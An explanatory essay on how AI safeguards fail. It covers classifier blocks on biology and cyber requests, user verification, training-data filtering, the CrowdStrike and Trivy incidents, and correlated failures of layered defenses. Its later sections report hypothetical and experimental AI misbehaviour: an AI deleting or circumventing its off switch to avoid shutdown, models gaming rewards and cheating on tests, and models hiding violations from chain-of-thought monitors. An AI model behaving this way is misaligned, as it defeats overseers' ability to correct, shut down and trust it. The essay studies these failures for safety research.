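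Neither Anthropic nor Constantin counts the experiments delayed or the flaws left unpatched, so the amount of harm from these blocks is unclear. It also depends on what Anthropic would have done without them. Biologists lost a powerful tool if Anthropic would have released Fable 5 anyway. If it would have held the model back, they lost little, since they could use the older model either way, and everyone else got Fable 5 sooner.

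A third group of blocks affected AI researchers. According to the software developer Simon Willison, a document published with Fable 5 disclosed that the model would "limit effectiveness" on requests aimed at building advanced language models, without telling the user. A researcher who got a poor answer could not have known whether the idea was bad or the safeguard had weakened the answer. After an outcry, Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers, Fortune (2026) reported.

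Visible fallbacks are fairer to users, although they also let attackers see when a classifier has caught them. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, recorded each switch to the older model in a separate log. Testers who missed those entries could still credit Fable 5 with the older model's work. All Fable 5 users also had to let Anthropic keep their prompts and the model's answers for 30 days, so this safeguard raised some of the same privacy problems as chat scanning.

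### Access for verified users

Anthropic's next fix was to verify who its users are. A question about malware is less likely to come from a criminal if the user is a known member of a hospital's security team. Misuse is rarer among verified users, so the company can block fewer of their requests without taking on much more risk.

The Cyber Verification Program does this for security professionals. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded it to three tiers, each including the company's most capable models with fewer blocks. A separate scheme, Project Glasswing, had already given Claude Mythos, a more powerful model, to organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic also has a Life Sciences Verification Program with more permissive safeguards for biology.

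These programmes help people who pass the checks, but applying takes time and means giving up some privacy. Applicants have to show who they are and what they work on, and the company has to store at least some of that information. The Discord leak showed that records collected to lift a restriction can become a target for attackers.

Small teams will probably find it harder to qualify. A large company can assign staff to the application and point to years of similar work, while a student or a volunteer who maintains free software may have little to show. Eligibility rules can also be narrow. To register for Anthropic's team plan for scientists, a person must be a principal investigator, or equivalent, at an academic or nonprofit research institution, though they can then add others in their lab. That plan covers subscriptions and usage, not lifting blocks, but a biology programme with the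 same rule would exclude start-ups, independent researchers and any junior scientist whose supervisor didn't apply.

Researchers in some countries face a more basic obstacle, because Anthropic does not let people there use Claude at all. TechSpot's *Anthropic says it blocked state-sponsored attempts to use Claude for bioweapons research* reports at least five cases in which suspected bad actors got around these controls. Honest scientists in the same countries are less likely to have a government's help to get around the controls, or to want to break the rules. These controls can therefore block many harmless people while letting in some dangerous ones.

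Being a scientist doesn't guarantee safe intent either. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*. If verified users face fewer blocks, verifying the wrong person could do more damage.

Verification also makes an account more valuable. A criminal who couldn't pass the checks might steal a verified engineer's password or pay an employee to share access. To catch this, the company would probably have to monitor verified users more closely than others, further reducing the privacy of people it has already decided to trust.

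### Leaving dangerous material out of training

A developer can instead try to build a model that knows less about the dangerous subject. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026. Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their computers. Moonshot could not rely on a classifier because whoever runs the model also controls any software around it.

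Before releasing the model, Moonshot removed material related to cybersecurity from the model's training texts and from its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026) reports that the aim was to weaken the model's hacking ability while preserving its general programming skill. In Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws in a controlled environment, the model scored 81%, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

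The model's failure rate on the test doubled from 9.5% to 19%, but it still scored 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous Kimi model scored only 33%. Removing the material therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement between the two models. Much of the rest probably came from better general programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep, because hacking requires many of the same skills as other programming.

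This approach avoids most of the side effects of a classifier. The model has no filter to flag an innocent question, and nobody has to store prompts or check passports. It also requires no extra computation when someone uses the model.

But everybody gets the weaker model, including defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models can improve security by letting more organisations check their own software, and those organisations would want the version that scored 90.5%. Anthropic can lift a block for a hospital's security team by changing its account settings, but Moonshot would have to train another model to restore the missing skill for selected users. It also can't take back published weights if they turn out to be too dangerous. Sharma and colleagues listed this inflexibility as a drawback of filtering training data, whereas developers can update a classifier when they find a new threat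 or false positive.

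## How a safeguard becomes a point of failure or attack

A company that can update a safeguard on every customer's computer within minutes can also break all those computers just as quickly, and so can an attacker who gets into its update system. Makers of security software have faced this risk for decades, and companies that install AI monitors in the same way will face it too.

### Why protective software is risky

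Security software needs a lot of power over the computer it protects, so many products run partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls everything else on the machine. Microsoft's *Windows Security best practices for integrating and managing security tools* (2024) gives three reasons: a program in the kernel can watch the whole system, start early enough to catch malware that loads before ordinary programs, and resist attackers who try to switch it off. But a failure in the kernel can stop the whole computer, whereas Windows can restart an ordinary program that fails.

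Organisations also usually install the same security software on all their machines, because any unguarded machine gives intruders a way in. One fault in that software can then affect every machine.

A scanner has to open a file to judge whether it is malicious, so attackers can choose what the scanner reads. In 2016, the Google researcher Tavis Ormandy found flaws in Symantec's antivirus products that an attacker could exploit just by emailing someone a file, because the scanner processed it before the recipient opened anything. AI monitors have a similar weakness because the text they read can include instructions or false claims meant to mislead them.

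Finally, attackers keep changing their methods, so security companies send out new detection rules quickly and often. They have less time to test a rule than they would have to test a new version of the program.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

All of these features except hostile input played a part in what CIO Dive calls the largest IT outage in history. CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that looks for signs of an attack on a customer's computers. New versions of Falcon came out in stages, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. They had much less control over its detection rules, which arrived separately as data files. The file that caused the outage contained such rules and was not part of Falcon's AI models.

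CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a version released in February 2024. That version added a new type of rule for spotting attacks that misuse named pipes, which Windows programs use to exchange data. The definition of this rule type listed 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values. The mismatch did no harm as long as every rule had a wildcard in the last field, because a wildcard accepts anything and Falcon never had to look up the missing value.

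Several checks failed to reveal the mismatch:

| Check | Why it missed the error |
|---|---|
| Automated tests during development | All the test rules had a wildcard in field 21 |
| Stress test on 5 March | The test rule accepted any value in every field |
| Four rules in live use from March and April | All had a wildcard in field 21 |
| Automatic validator on 19 July | It compared the new rules with the definition, which wrongly promised 21 values |

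At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more rules, one of which required a specific value in field 21. When Falcon tried to read that value, it went past the end of the list into invalid memory. Because this happened in the kernel, Windows crashed as well.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. By then it had affected 8.5 million devices, according to Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024). That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but many belonged to organisations that run critical services, including airlines, banks and emergency services. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reports network disruptions at 759 of 2,232 American hospitals at the time of the update. Of the nearly 1,100 internet services examined, 239 were directly involved in patient care.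 These figures don't include injuries to patients. Fortune 500 companies alone lost more than $5 billion.

Recovery took much longer than releasing the file. Withdrawing it did not help computers that had already received it and kept crashing at startup. Someone had to boot each one in safe mode, which loads only the essentials, and delete the file, according to GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices*. By 29 July, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online.

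CrowdStrike corrected the mismatch, added the missing checks and began to release rules in stages. If a first stage had covered 1% of the same machines and revealed the fault, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. But staged releases make customers in the later stages wait longer for protection against new attacks.

Microsoft is attempting a deeper change by letting security products run outside the kernel, like ordinary apps. *The Windows Resiliency Initiative* (June 2025) announced a private preview of the system. CIO Dive reports that the move could take years and would weaken some defences. A program in the kernel can stop a malicious process before it does anything, but an ordinary app can detect the process only after it has started. Malware would also have the same powers as the security program and could try to shut it down. Tony Anscombe of the security company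 ESET, which is working with Microsoft, expects some security software to stay in the kernel.

### The Trivy attack of March 2026

CrowdStrike's outage was an accident, but in March 2026 attackers deliberately used a security tool, Trivy, to reach the organisations that relied on it. Trivy is a free scanner that checks software for known flaws. Many developers run it automatically each time they build a program, on systems that also hold passwords and access keys.

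Aqua Security, the company that maintains Trivy, gives a timeline of the attack in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). In late February, attackers exploited a badly configured part of the project's automated release system and stole an access token. The Trivy team disclosed the break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, so the attackers still had access.

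On 19 March, the attackers published a malicious version of the Trivy scanner. They also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on a component that runs the scanner automatically, so developers who asked for an old, trusted version by its label received malicious code. This code collected passwords and keys before running the real scan, so users saw the results they expected. The team removed the malicious releases within about three hours, but the attackers got back in on 22 March and published more.

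The European Commission was one of the victims. CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions, concluded with "high confidence" that the attackers had got in through Trivy. The Commission had received the malicious version through its normal updates, and the break-in began on the day of the release. The attackers stole a key to the Commission's cloud accounts and took about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some email content. The data came from a web hosting service, and the breach affected up to 71 of its clients, at least 29 of them other EU bodies. The Commission's security staff received their first alerts five days after the attackers stole the key.

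The attack may also have spread to software for AI developers. LiteLLM, a tool that connects programs to many language models, had two compromised releases that month. *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, a notice from the Turkish university METU, quotes LiteLLM's developers as believing that the compromise began with the Trivy scanner in their security checks. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) announced a clean version on 30 March, built on a new release system with more isolation and stronger checks.

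Aqua found no sign that the attack had affected its paid products, which use a separate copy of Trivy. That copy lags behind the free version, and the company reviews new code for security before adding it. The delay protected customers in this case, but a delay in receiving detection rules can leave them exposed. An organisation can't simply install every security update immediately or hold them all back, because both policies have failed.

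CERT-EU recommended that organisations update to a safe version of Trivy, continue regular scans and give automated tools access only to the credentials they need. Restricting credentials limits the damage attackers can do through any compromised tool.

### The outages of November 2026

Routine repairs can also cause failures. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes a run of outages between 11 and 17 November that hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration, United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase, Apple, Marriott and the National Security Agency (NSA). The aviation failure led to the longest nationwide ground stop in 25 years. The US government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. In a separate incident, an attack breached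 an unclassified CIA system.

Microsoft blamed its outage partly on a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said that AI had not caused it. Only the NSA's outage had a reported link to AI. In October, AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world, and organisations hurried to patch them. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, told Fox News that some systems did "not come back up" after the patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. The agency said only that a classified network had gone offline during scheduled maintenance.

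If Clayton is right, AI contributed to the outage by finding real flaws faster than organisations could safely fix them. Delaying the fixes would also have been risky. Grantham-Philips and colleagues cite a Google report that attackers use language models to study security patches and identify the flaws they fix. Once a patch is public, anyone who hasn't installed it becomes an easier target, so organisations have less time to test it first.

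### Layers and the holes they share

Since any one safeguard can fail, engineers often use several. The psychologist James Reason compared layered safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only when the holes in all the slices line up. Imperfect safeguards can therefore be useful together, but the benefit depends on whether they fail in different cases.

Suppose two filters check each request to an AI system, either of them can block it, and each misses 10% of dangerous requests. If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, or 1%. If some requests are hard for both filters, the share is larger:

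P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here p is the share that each filter misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. When ρ is 0, the misses are independent, and when ρ is 1, both filters miss exactly the same requests. The first term is the result if the misses were independent, and the second is the extra overlap due to correlation.

| Correlation | Dangerous requests that both filters miss | Share of the first filter's misses that the second catches |
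|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 63% |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 36% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

If two filters each miss 10% of dangerous requests, even a modest correlation of 0.3 between their misses nearly quadruples the share that gets past both, from 1% to 3.7%. A weaker second filter that works differently can therefore be better. If it misses 30% of dangerous requests, independently of the first, 3% get past both.

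Extra filters also add false positives. If each wrongly flags 1% of innocent requests, two independent filters block about 2% of them, and ten block nearly 10%. Correlation helps here, because filters that make the same mistakes block fewer additional requests. An operator could reduce false positives by blocking a request only when two filters both flag it, but a dangerous request would then get through if either filter missed it. If the two filters were independent and each missed 10% of dangerous requests, 19% would get through.

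It is harder to make filters fail independently when someone is attacking them than when failures are accidental, as with equipment. An attacker who can try thousands of prompts will keep searching for one that passes every filter. The average overlap in the filters' failures on ordinary test cases may then be a poor guide to how well they resist a determined attack.

### Do AI safety methods fail together?

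AI companies increasingly rely on layers of safeguards, but researchers know little about how much the layers' weaknesses overlap. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) examines seven methods for making AI systems behave as their developers intend. If ten methods each failed independently 10% of the time, all ten would fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always failed together, they would do so in 10% of cases, which is worse than a single method that fails 1% of the time.

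Dung and Mai compared the methods against seven conditions that could make them fail, such as a model pretending to share its developers' goals during training, or the good behaviour it learns not carrying over to new situations. The table below shows how many of these conditions threaten each method, according to their summary.

| Method | How it works | Conditions that threaten it |
|---|---|---|
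| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | People rate a model's answers, and training favours the kind they prefer | 5 |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback | Another AI does some or all of the rating | 6 |
| Weak-to-strong generalization | A weaker supervisor trains a more capable model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, with 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and adjust a model's internal representations of ideas such as honesty | 2 |
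| Scientist AI | Developers build a system that explains and predicts but does not pursue goals | 1, with 2 unclear |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks into parts for weaker AIs, whose combined work trains a stronger one | 2 |

The first three methods are the cheapest to add to current training, but all three could fail under the same five conditions. Using them together would therefore give less protection than three methods that fail independently. Scientist AI and iterated amplification share fewer weaknesses with them, but would cost more or produce less capable systems, so a company competing with others has little reason to adopt them. Dung and Mai see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, which have different weaknesses, although nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model.

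This argument is based on how the methods work and doesn't measure how often they fail together. Two methods can share five weaknesses and still rarely fail at the same time if the conditions that trigger them are rare. Some of the ratings are debatable. According to the summary, neither deception nor secret cooperation between AIs threatens iterated amplification, but the discussion names both as possible problems. Dung and Mai left out monitors, which they consider promising because monitors differ from training methods, though a monitor built from the same model as the system it watches might differ less.

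### When extra safeguards cause accidents

Overlapping weaknesses can make an extra safeguard useless. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that adding one could also make a system more dangerous. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, he thought that risky systems would eventually have serious accidents, however hard people tried to prevent them, if they were both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts affect one another in ways operators can't foresee or easily observe. In a tightly coupled system, one event quickly leads to the next, leaving operators little room to step in. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

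At Three Mile Island, a relief valve meant to protect the reactor from high pressure stuck open and let cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the plant had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Each safety device and indicator had a sensible purpose, but each also added something that could fail or mislead the operators.

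The CrowdStrike outage is a good example of tight coupling, since one file reached millions of machines before anyone could stop it. It is a weaker example of unforeseeable complexity, because checking the length of a list would have prevented the crash, and a trial on a single computer might have too. Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because he gave no precise way to measure complexity or coupling and did not predict how often accidents would happen.

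Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear weapons, asked in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) whether more guards would make nuclear sites safer. He described three ways extra protection can backfire.

An extra safeguard may create a common-mode failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards at once. CrowdStrike's tests shared a cause of failure because they all used wildcards. Adding guards also adds people who could help thieves from the inside. At the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit in 1966, a piece of metal that engineers had added as a safety feature broke loose and blocked the coolant, and part of the fuel melted.

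Extra safeguards can also lead people to rely on one another's checks. In 1994, two American fighter jets shot down two American helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people. The lead pilot had misidentified the helicopters as Iraqi and took an ambiguous reply from the second pilot as confirmation. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) similarly attributes the release of the faulty rules partly to "trust in the checks performed in the Content Validator".

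Finally, Sagan was concerned that people who feel protected may use a system in riskier ways. For example, an organisation with more guards might store more dangerous material on one site.

### Do people really become careless?

Sagan's cases show that extra protection can lead people to rely on other checks or use a system in riskier ways. But the cases were chosen because they ended in disaster, so they can't show how often extra protection makes things worse overall. Experiments and accident statistics give a better idea of that.

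The first problem is that people monitor a machine less carefully because it is usually right, which psychologists call automation complacency. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Some had an automated aid that was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to report an event, students using it noticed the event about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without it. In a later experiment by the same research group, pairs missed such events about as often as people working alone.

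Wrong AI suggestions can mislead experts too. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced group rated 82% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced group, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%.

These results describe cases in which the machine was wrong. Whether a person does better with the machine than alone depends on how often that happens. If a person alone catches 80% of problems and a tool catches 90%, an equally alert person using the tool would ideally catch 98%. If complacency makes the person notice only 20% of what the tool misses, the total drops to 92%, which wastes most of the person's contribution but is still better than 80%. With a weaker tool that catches 70%, the total would be 76%, and the person would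 do better without it.

The Swedish MASAI trial, which included more than 100,000 women, tested AI in real breast cancer screening. Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers than the standard pairs of radiologists and had 44% less reading to do. Some of the radiologists using AI may well have become complacent, but not enough to cancel the benefit.

The evidence on riskier use, or risk compensation, comes mainly from road safety. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving more dangerously, which cancelled out the lives saved. Later research has mostly found smaller effects. Cohen and Einav (2003) found that seat belt laws reduced deaths among people in cars without significantly increasing deaths among pedestrians and cyclists. In a 2019 review, Esmaeilikia and colleagues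 found that only two of 23 studies clearly supported the idea that cyclists take more risks when they wear helmets.

Antilock brakes are an exception. A 2009 evaluation by the US road safety agency found that they prevented about 6% of crashes involving cars but had close to no net effect on fatal crashes. Drivers may have gone faster, as Tenner suggested, but there could be other explanations.

James Hedlund's *Risky business* (2000), a review of this research, helps explain the difference. He concluded that people are more likely to compensate for a safety measure when they notice it, it affects them, they have a reason to behave differently and they are free to do so. For example, a driver can feel antilock brakes working but soon forgets a seat belt.

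By Hedlund's criteria, AI developers are more likely than cyclists to respond to a safeguard by taking more risk. They know exactly which safeguards they have, they earn money by releasing more powerful models, and they usually decide when to release them. Anthropic's biology classifier, for example, let the company release Claude Fable 5 sooner. That may have been reasonable, just as good brakes can justify faster trains. But if the classifier failed, the damage would now be greater than if the company had held the model back.

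Compensation has to be large to cancel the benefit of an effective safeguard. If a filter prevents 80% of the harm from each use of a system, and people respond by using the system twice as much, total harm still falls by 60%. Use would have to grow fivefold to return harm to its earlier level. If the filter prevented only 20%, a 25% increase in use would be enough.

### The reply from high-reliability researchers

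Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, studied organisations that run complex, tightly coupled systems with few serious accidents. One example is an aircraft carrier, where crews launch and land jets within seconds of one another on a crowded deck full of fuel and weapons. Several people watch each landing, and even a junior sailor who sees a hazard can call a halt. The crews train constantly, report their own mistakes and let whoever knows most about a problem take charge in an emergency.

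On this view, the problems Sagan describes come from poor organisation and are avoidable. Overlapping checks work if people treat each one as their own responsibility. CrowdStrike's outage partly supports this, because the company could have tested each new rule on a working computer before sending it to customers, and has since begun to do so.

Sagan had tested this optimistic view in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, which had never exploded by accident. He found more close calls than that record suggested, some of them caused by safeguards. In 1968, a B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near an American base in Greenland with radar for detecting Soviet missiles. The plane had been circling to check that the base was still there. If it had hit the base and cut off contact, commanders could have mistaken the accident for the start of an attack.

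The Berkeley researchers also chose organisations that already had good safety records, so their studies can't show that the same habits would have prevented accidents elsewhere. The habits are expensive and depend on practice. An aircraft carrier's crew finds out within seconds whether a landing went well, and can practise many times a day. A team that guards an AI system against rare, catastrophic misuse gets little such feedback unless it regularly attacks its own safeguards.

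## How a trained system works around each patch

Students buy humanizers because they have something to gain, but a trained AI can get around a safeguard without planning to. Training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score, so when developers penalise one bad behaviour, the behaviour that now scores best replaces it. That may be the behaviour they wanted or a close variant of the one they penalised.

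### Patch resistance

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on making AI systems pursue what their makers intend, wrote about this danger in the 2010s on Arbital, a website for explaining technical ideas. Arbital's *Patch resistance* describes problems that simple fixes tend to recreate somewhere else. *Nearest unblocked strategy* explains that when a fix blocks one behaviour, the system switches to the best option the fix does not cover, which is often very similar to the blocked one.

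In Yudkowsky's main example, programmers want an off switch for an AI that has a fixed goal and can rewrite its own code.

| What the programmers add | What the AI does next | Why the patch fails |
|---|---|---|
| A shutdown function in the code | Deletes the function | Keeping the function does nothing for the AI's goal |
| A penalty of a million points for deleting the function or blocking a shutdown | Writes another function that restarts it afterwards | The shutdown still takes place |
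| A penalty of a million points for running after a shutdown | Builds a separate system to carry on its work | The original AI really is off |

The AI in this story can achieve more of almost any goal while it is running, so even if it doesn't care about survival, it has the same reason to look for another workaround after each patch.

A goal simpler than what people want can also cause patch resistance. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, programmers tell an AI to make people happy. It begins with jokes and household chores, and later plans to give people heroin. The programmers penalise that, so it turns to cocaine, and then to inventing a new drug they haven't penalised. Later it turns to paying humans to administer heroin, and then to advertising it.

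The same loop can be written as a formula. Let Uᵢ be the AI's utility function in round i, which gives every plan a score, and let Xᵢ be the plan with the highest score among those the AI can think of. If people dislike Xᵢ, they subtract a penalty Pᵢ from every plan that fits their description of it:

Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ − Pᵢ

The best plan under Uᵢ₊₁ may be harmless until the AI becomes more capable and can think of more plans. The new best plan, Xᵢ₊₁, is then likely to be similar to Xᵢ but just outside the description in Pᵢ.

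Suppose jokes score 10 and heroin scores 100. A penalty of 100 on heroin brings its score down to 0, and the AI goes back to telling jokes. If it later learns about cocaine, which scores 98, it will switch to that, because the penalty applies only to heroin. Until then the patch works, so the programmers have good reason to think they fixed the problem.

The argument depends on three conditions. First, something must be searching for whatever meets the goal, so that blocking one answer leads it to others. Second, the options must be too varied for anyone to list all the near neighbours of a banned one, which is true of drugs but not of squares in noughts and crosses. Third, people must have specified only part of what they value. Chess programs search a huge number of positions, but nobody has to keep patching their definition of a win, because the rules define checkmate exactly.

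### Ways out of the loop

Paul Christiano, who later helped develop the method of training language models on human feedback, agreed in a comment on Yudkowsky's argument that an AI told to maximise something except in certain forbidden ways seemed bound to fail. But he thought reasonable people would see this and build something else. He argued that if nobody can define the goal explicitly, developers should avoid systems that maximise an explicitly defined goal. Yudkowsky suspected that the alternatives, such as an AI that does what its overseer would approve of, would also maximise something once somebody worked out the details.

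Christiano was right that developers would not write a chatbot's values as a formula. A language model first learns from a vast amount of human text. But developers then train it with reinforcement learning, which searches for whatever earns reward. The search condition can therefore hold for the training process even if the finished model isn't maximising anything.

Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, suggested that an AI could learn from the pattern of its patches. In his example, a cleaning robot knocks over a white vase, and its owners forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one and gets another rule. After a few such rules, a person would understand that the owners don't want any vases broken, and perhaps that they care about their belongings in general. Armstrong hoped an AI could make the same inference, but was unsure whether it might learn to manipulate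 people instead. The same rules also fit the lesson that the robot shouldn't let anyone see it break a vase.

Yudkowsky himself suggested whitelisting, which means allowing only the kinds of plan that people have approved. A new drug would then be off limits even if nobody had anticipated it. But a whitelist also rules out good ideas that nobody has approved yet, much as Claude Fable 5's biology block stopped harmless research.

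### A precise fix for the off switch

The patches in the off-switch story were crude, and a more careful design might avoid the problem. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong examined one such design in *Corrigibility* (2015). An AI is corrigible if it cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off.

Suppose an AI expects to score 100 if it finishes its task and 0 if someone presses the off button. It then has a reason to keep people away from the button. If the programmers offer it 150 points for shutting down, it has a reason to get the button pressed. Armstrong's proposal, utility indifference, sets the two outcomes exactly equal by adding a correction, θ:

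- If nobody presses the button, the AI's score is its normal score, N.
- If somebody presses it, the AI's score is its shutdown score, S, plus θ.

θ = (expected N if nobody presses) − (expected S if somebody presses)

In this example θ is 100. The AI expects 100 points whether or not anyone presses the button, so it gains nothing by making a press more or less likely.

This removes the reason to resist, but Soares and colleagues found that it leaves the AI with no reason to keep the button working. If maintaining the button lowers the AI's score by one point, the AI expects 99 points with a working button and 100 with a broken one, so it lets the button break. For the same reason, it won't give an off switch to any new AI it builds.

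The formula also makes the AI plan as if no shutdown will ever happen, because θ makes up for anything that goes wrong after one. An AI running a chemical plant would skip even preparations for a safe shutdown that take little effort. Programmers could add a penalty for neglecting the button or skipping these preparations, but that would be another patch.

Soares and colleagues concluded that none of the proposals they examined met all their requirements. Their analysis assumes an AI that perfectly maximises a known utility function, which no current model does. But it shows that a fix can work exactly as its formula is specified and still have serious side effects.

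### Patching a reward during training

Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko kept finding ways round new rules as early as the 1980s. It designed fleets for a naval wargame whose rules required each fleet to hold some ships back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as the tenders, so that damaged ships at the front could swap places with fresh ones. The organisers changed the rules to slow down these swaps, but Lenat wrote that the changes created more loopholes than they removed. One new loophole was for a fleet to sink its own damaged ship so that it wouldn't make the other ships less agile.

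Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, built a loop much like Yudkowsky's into the training of a language model. Their starting point was a reward model, a program trained to score answers as people would. During training, a language model often learns to raise this score without giving better answers, which researchers call reward hacking. The team's method gives each answer

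reward = reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Every five training steps, a second AI read 32 recent answers, looked for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour, and could add one penalty to the list. The system dropped a penalty once sampled answers no longer triggered it.

The team trained one model to reply to counselling patients and another to write stories. Without penalties, the counselling model learned to begin about 60% of its replies with "Okay", and the story model learned to use the word "galactic" in almost every story. The counselling model's score on an outside benchmark rose to 3.69 and then fell to 3.39, while the reward model's score kept rising. With penalties, the benchmark score peaked at 3.92 and ended at 3.84. The same AI wrote the penalties and judged this benchmark, which could have biased the result, but a different AI judge also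 preferred the model trained with penalties.

The patches helped, but the patching did not end. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, while the most common ones persisted at a low rate and stayed on the list, which tended to grow. The team then tried to fix the reward model itself by adding about 15,000 training examples that targeted the habits it had wrongly rewarded. A model trained against the new version still exploited it, mostly through different habits.

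Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tried something similar with laws and commercial rules. They reconstructed 32 real sets of rules, including American drug patent law and airline ticket conditions, as they stood before certain loopholes were closed. A language model proposed strategies, and a simulator scored the results. Each time a strategy exploited a loophole, the system wrote a patch and added it to the model's instructions, and any strategy that violated a patch earned no reward.

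Nobody told the model to look for loopholes, but its strategies after training matched 61% of the historical ones. In the patent case, it first found a way to repeatedly delay cheaper generic drugs, which Congress had restricted in 2003. It then found payments to keep generics off the market, which the Supreme Court had opened to legal challenge in 2013.

The team extended training from 10 to 100 rounds in five of the cases. Scores peaked early, but new loopholes kept accumulating until the end. Many later strategies reused an earlier trick, reworded to fit the patches better. Making the penalties up to 20 times larger delayed the first loophole but did not greatly reduce the share of loopholes the model eventually found.

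This is strong evidence that a trained model can behave as Yudkowsky predicted, although the experiment's design encouraged it. A strategy received the most reward if it obeyed every patch and beat the best score so far, so training directly rewarded finding the next gap. The model's training data probably also described some of the real loopholes. The model found about 52% of the loopholes planted in rules that the researchers had invented, no more than the best of the simpler searches, which involved no training. Many of the later loopholes scored poorly, so finding more loopholes did not necessarily mean more harm.

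Penalties can work well when researchers can check whether an answer is right. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a small model could either solve a task or pass by cheating. With a fixed penalty for each detected cheat, its true performance recovered and kept improving. Removing examples of cheating from its earlier training data kept cheating close to zero from the start. This fits Yudkowsky's conditions, because a task with a checkable answer is more like chess than like human happiness.

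Sometimes adding one sentence to the instructions is enough to stop the cheating. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave AI agents programming tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification. Five of the seven models cheated to pass the test, in 88% of attempts overall. When the researchers added a sentence stating whether the test or the specification had priority, no model cheated in 280 attempts, and in 279 of them the agent left the test failing and reported the conflict. The five models had apparently misjudged an unclear instruction. They were also not being trained during the experiment, so nothing rewarded them for finding a way around the new sentence.

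Whether a patch lasts therefore depends a good deal on how much training pressure it faces afterward. A clear instruction can permanently correct a misunderstanding, but a penalty in a long training run has to withstand thousands of attempts to score well despite it.

### When a penalty teaches a model to hide

Many models write out their reasoning, or chain of thought, before they answer or act. A monitor can read this text, which is often surprisingly frank. In the programming study, for example, agents justified cheating by calling the tests "the source of truth". If developers penalise such passages, the model can earn a better score by leaving them out and cheating anyway.

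Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, analyses the incentives behind this. In a simple version, breaking a rule adds g to a model's reward, the monitor notices with probability d, and the penalty is F. Breaking the rule pays when

g > d × F

If the gain from breaking a rule (g) is 10, the penalty when caught (F) is 100 and the monitor detects half of all violations, the expected penalty is 50 and the model does better by obeying the rule. But suppose the monitor detects 95% of violations in some tasks and 5% in others, and the model can distinguish the two kinds of task. It then gets the most reward by obeying the rule in the first kind and breaking it in the second, where the expected penalty is only 5. Improving the monitor reduces the number of such opportunities, but more training can make the model better at finding them.

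Baum, Binkytė and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarded for Not Getting Caught*, go further and argue that rewards can only teach a model to weigh the penalty for breaking a rule against the gain. They compare a trained model to a driver who slows down for a speed camera and then speeds up again. For example, an AI agent that negotiates by email might be required to keep its client's messages confidential. In monitored cases, an agent that always obeys earns the same reward as one that obeys only when a leak would be noticed. If leaking a message is the only way to close a deal and the monitor misses it, the agent that leaks earns more.

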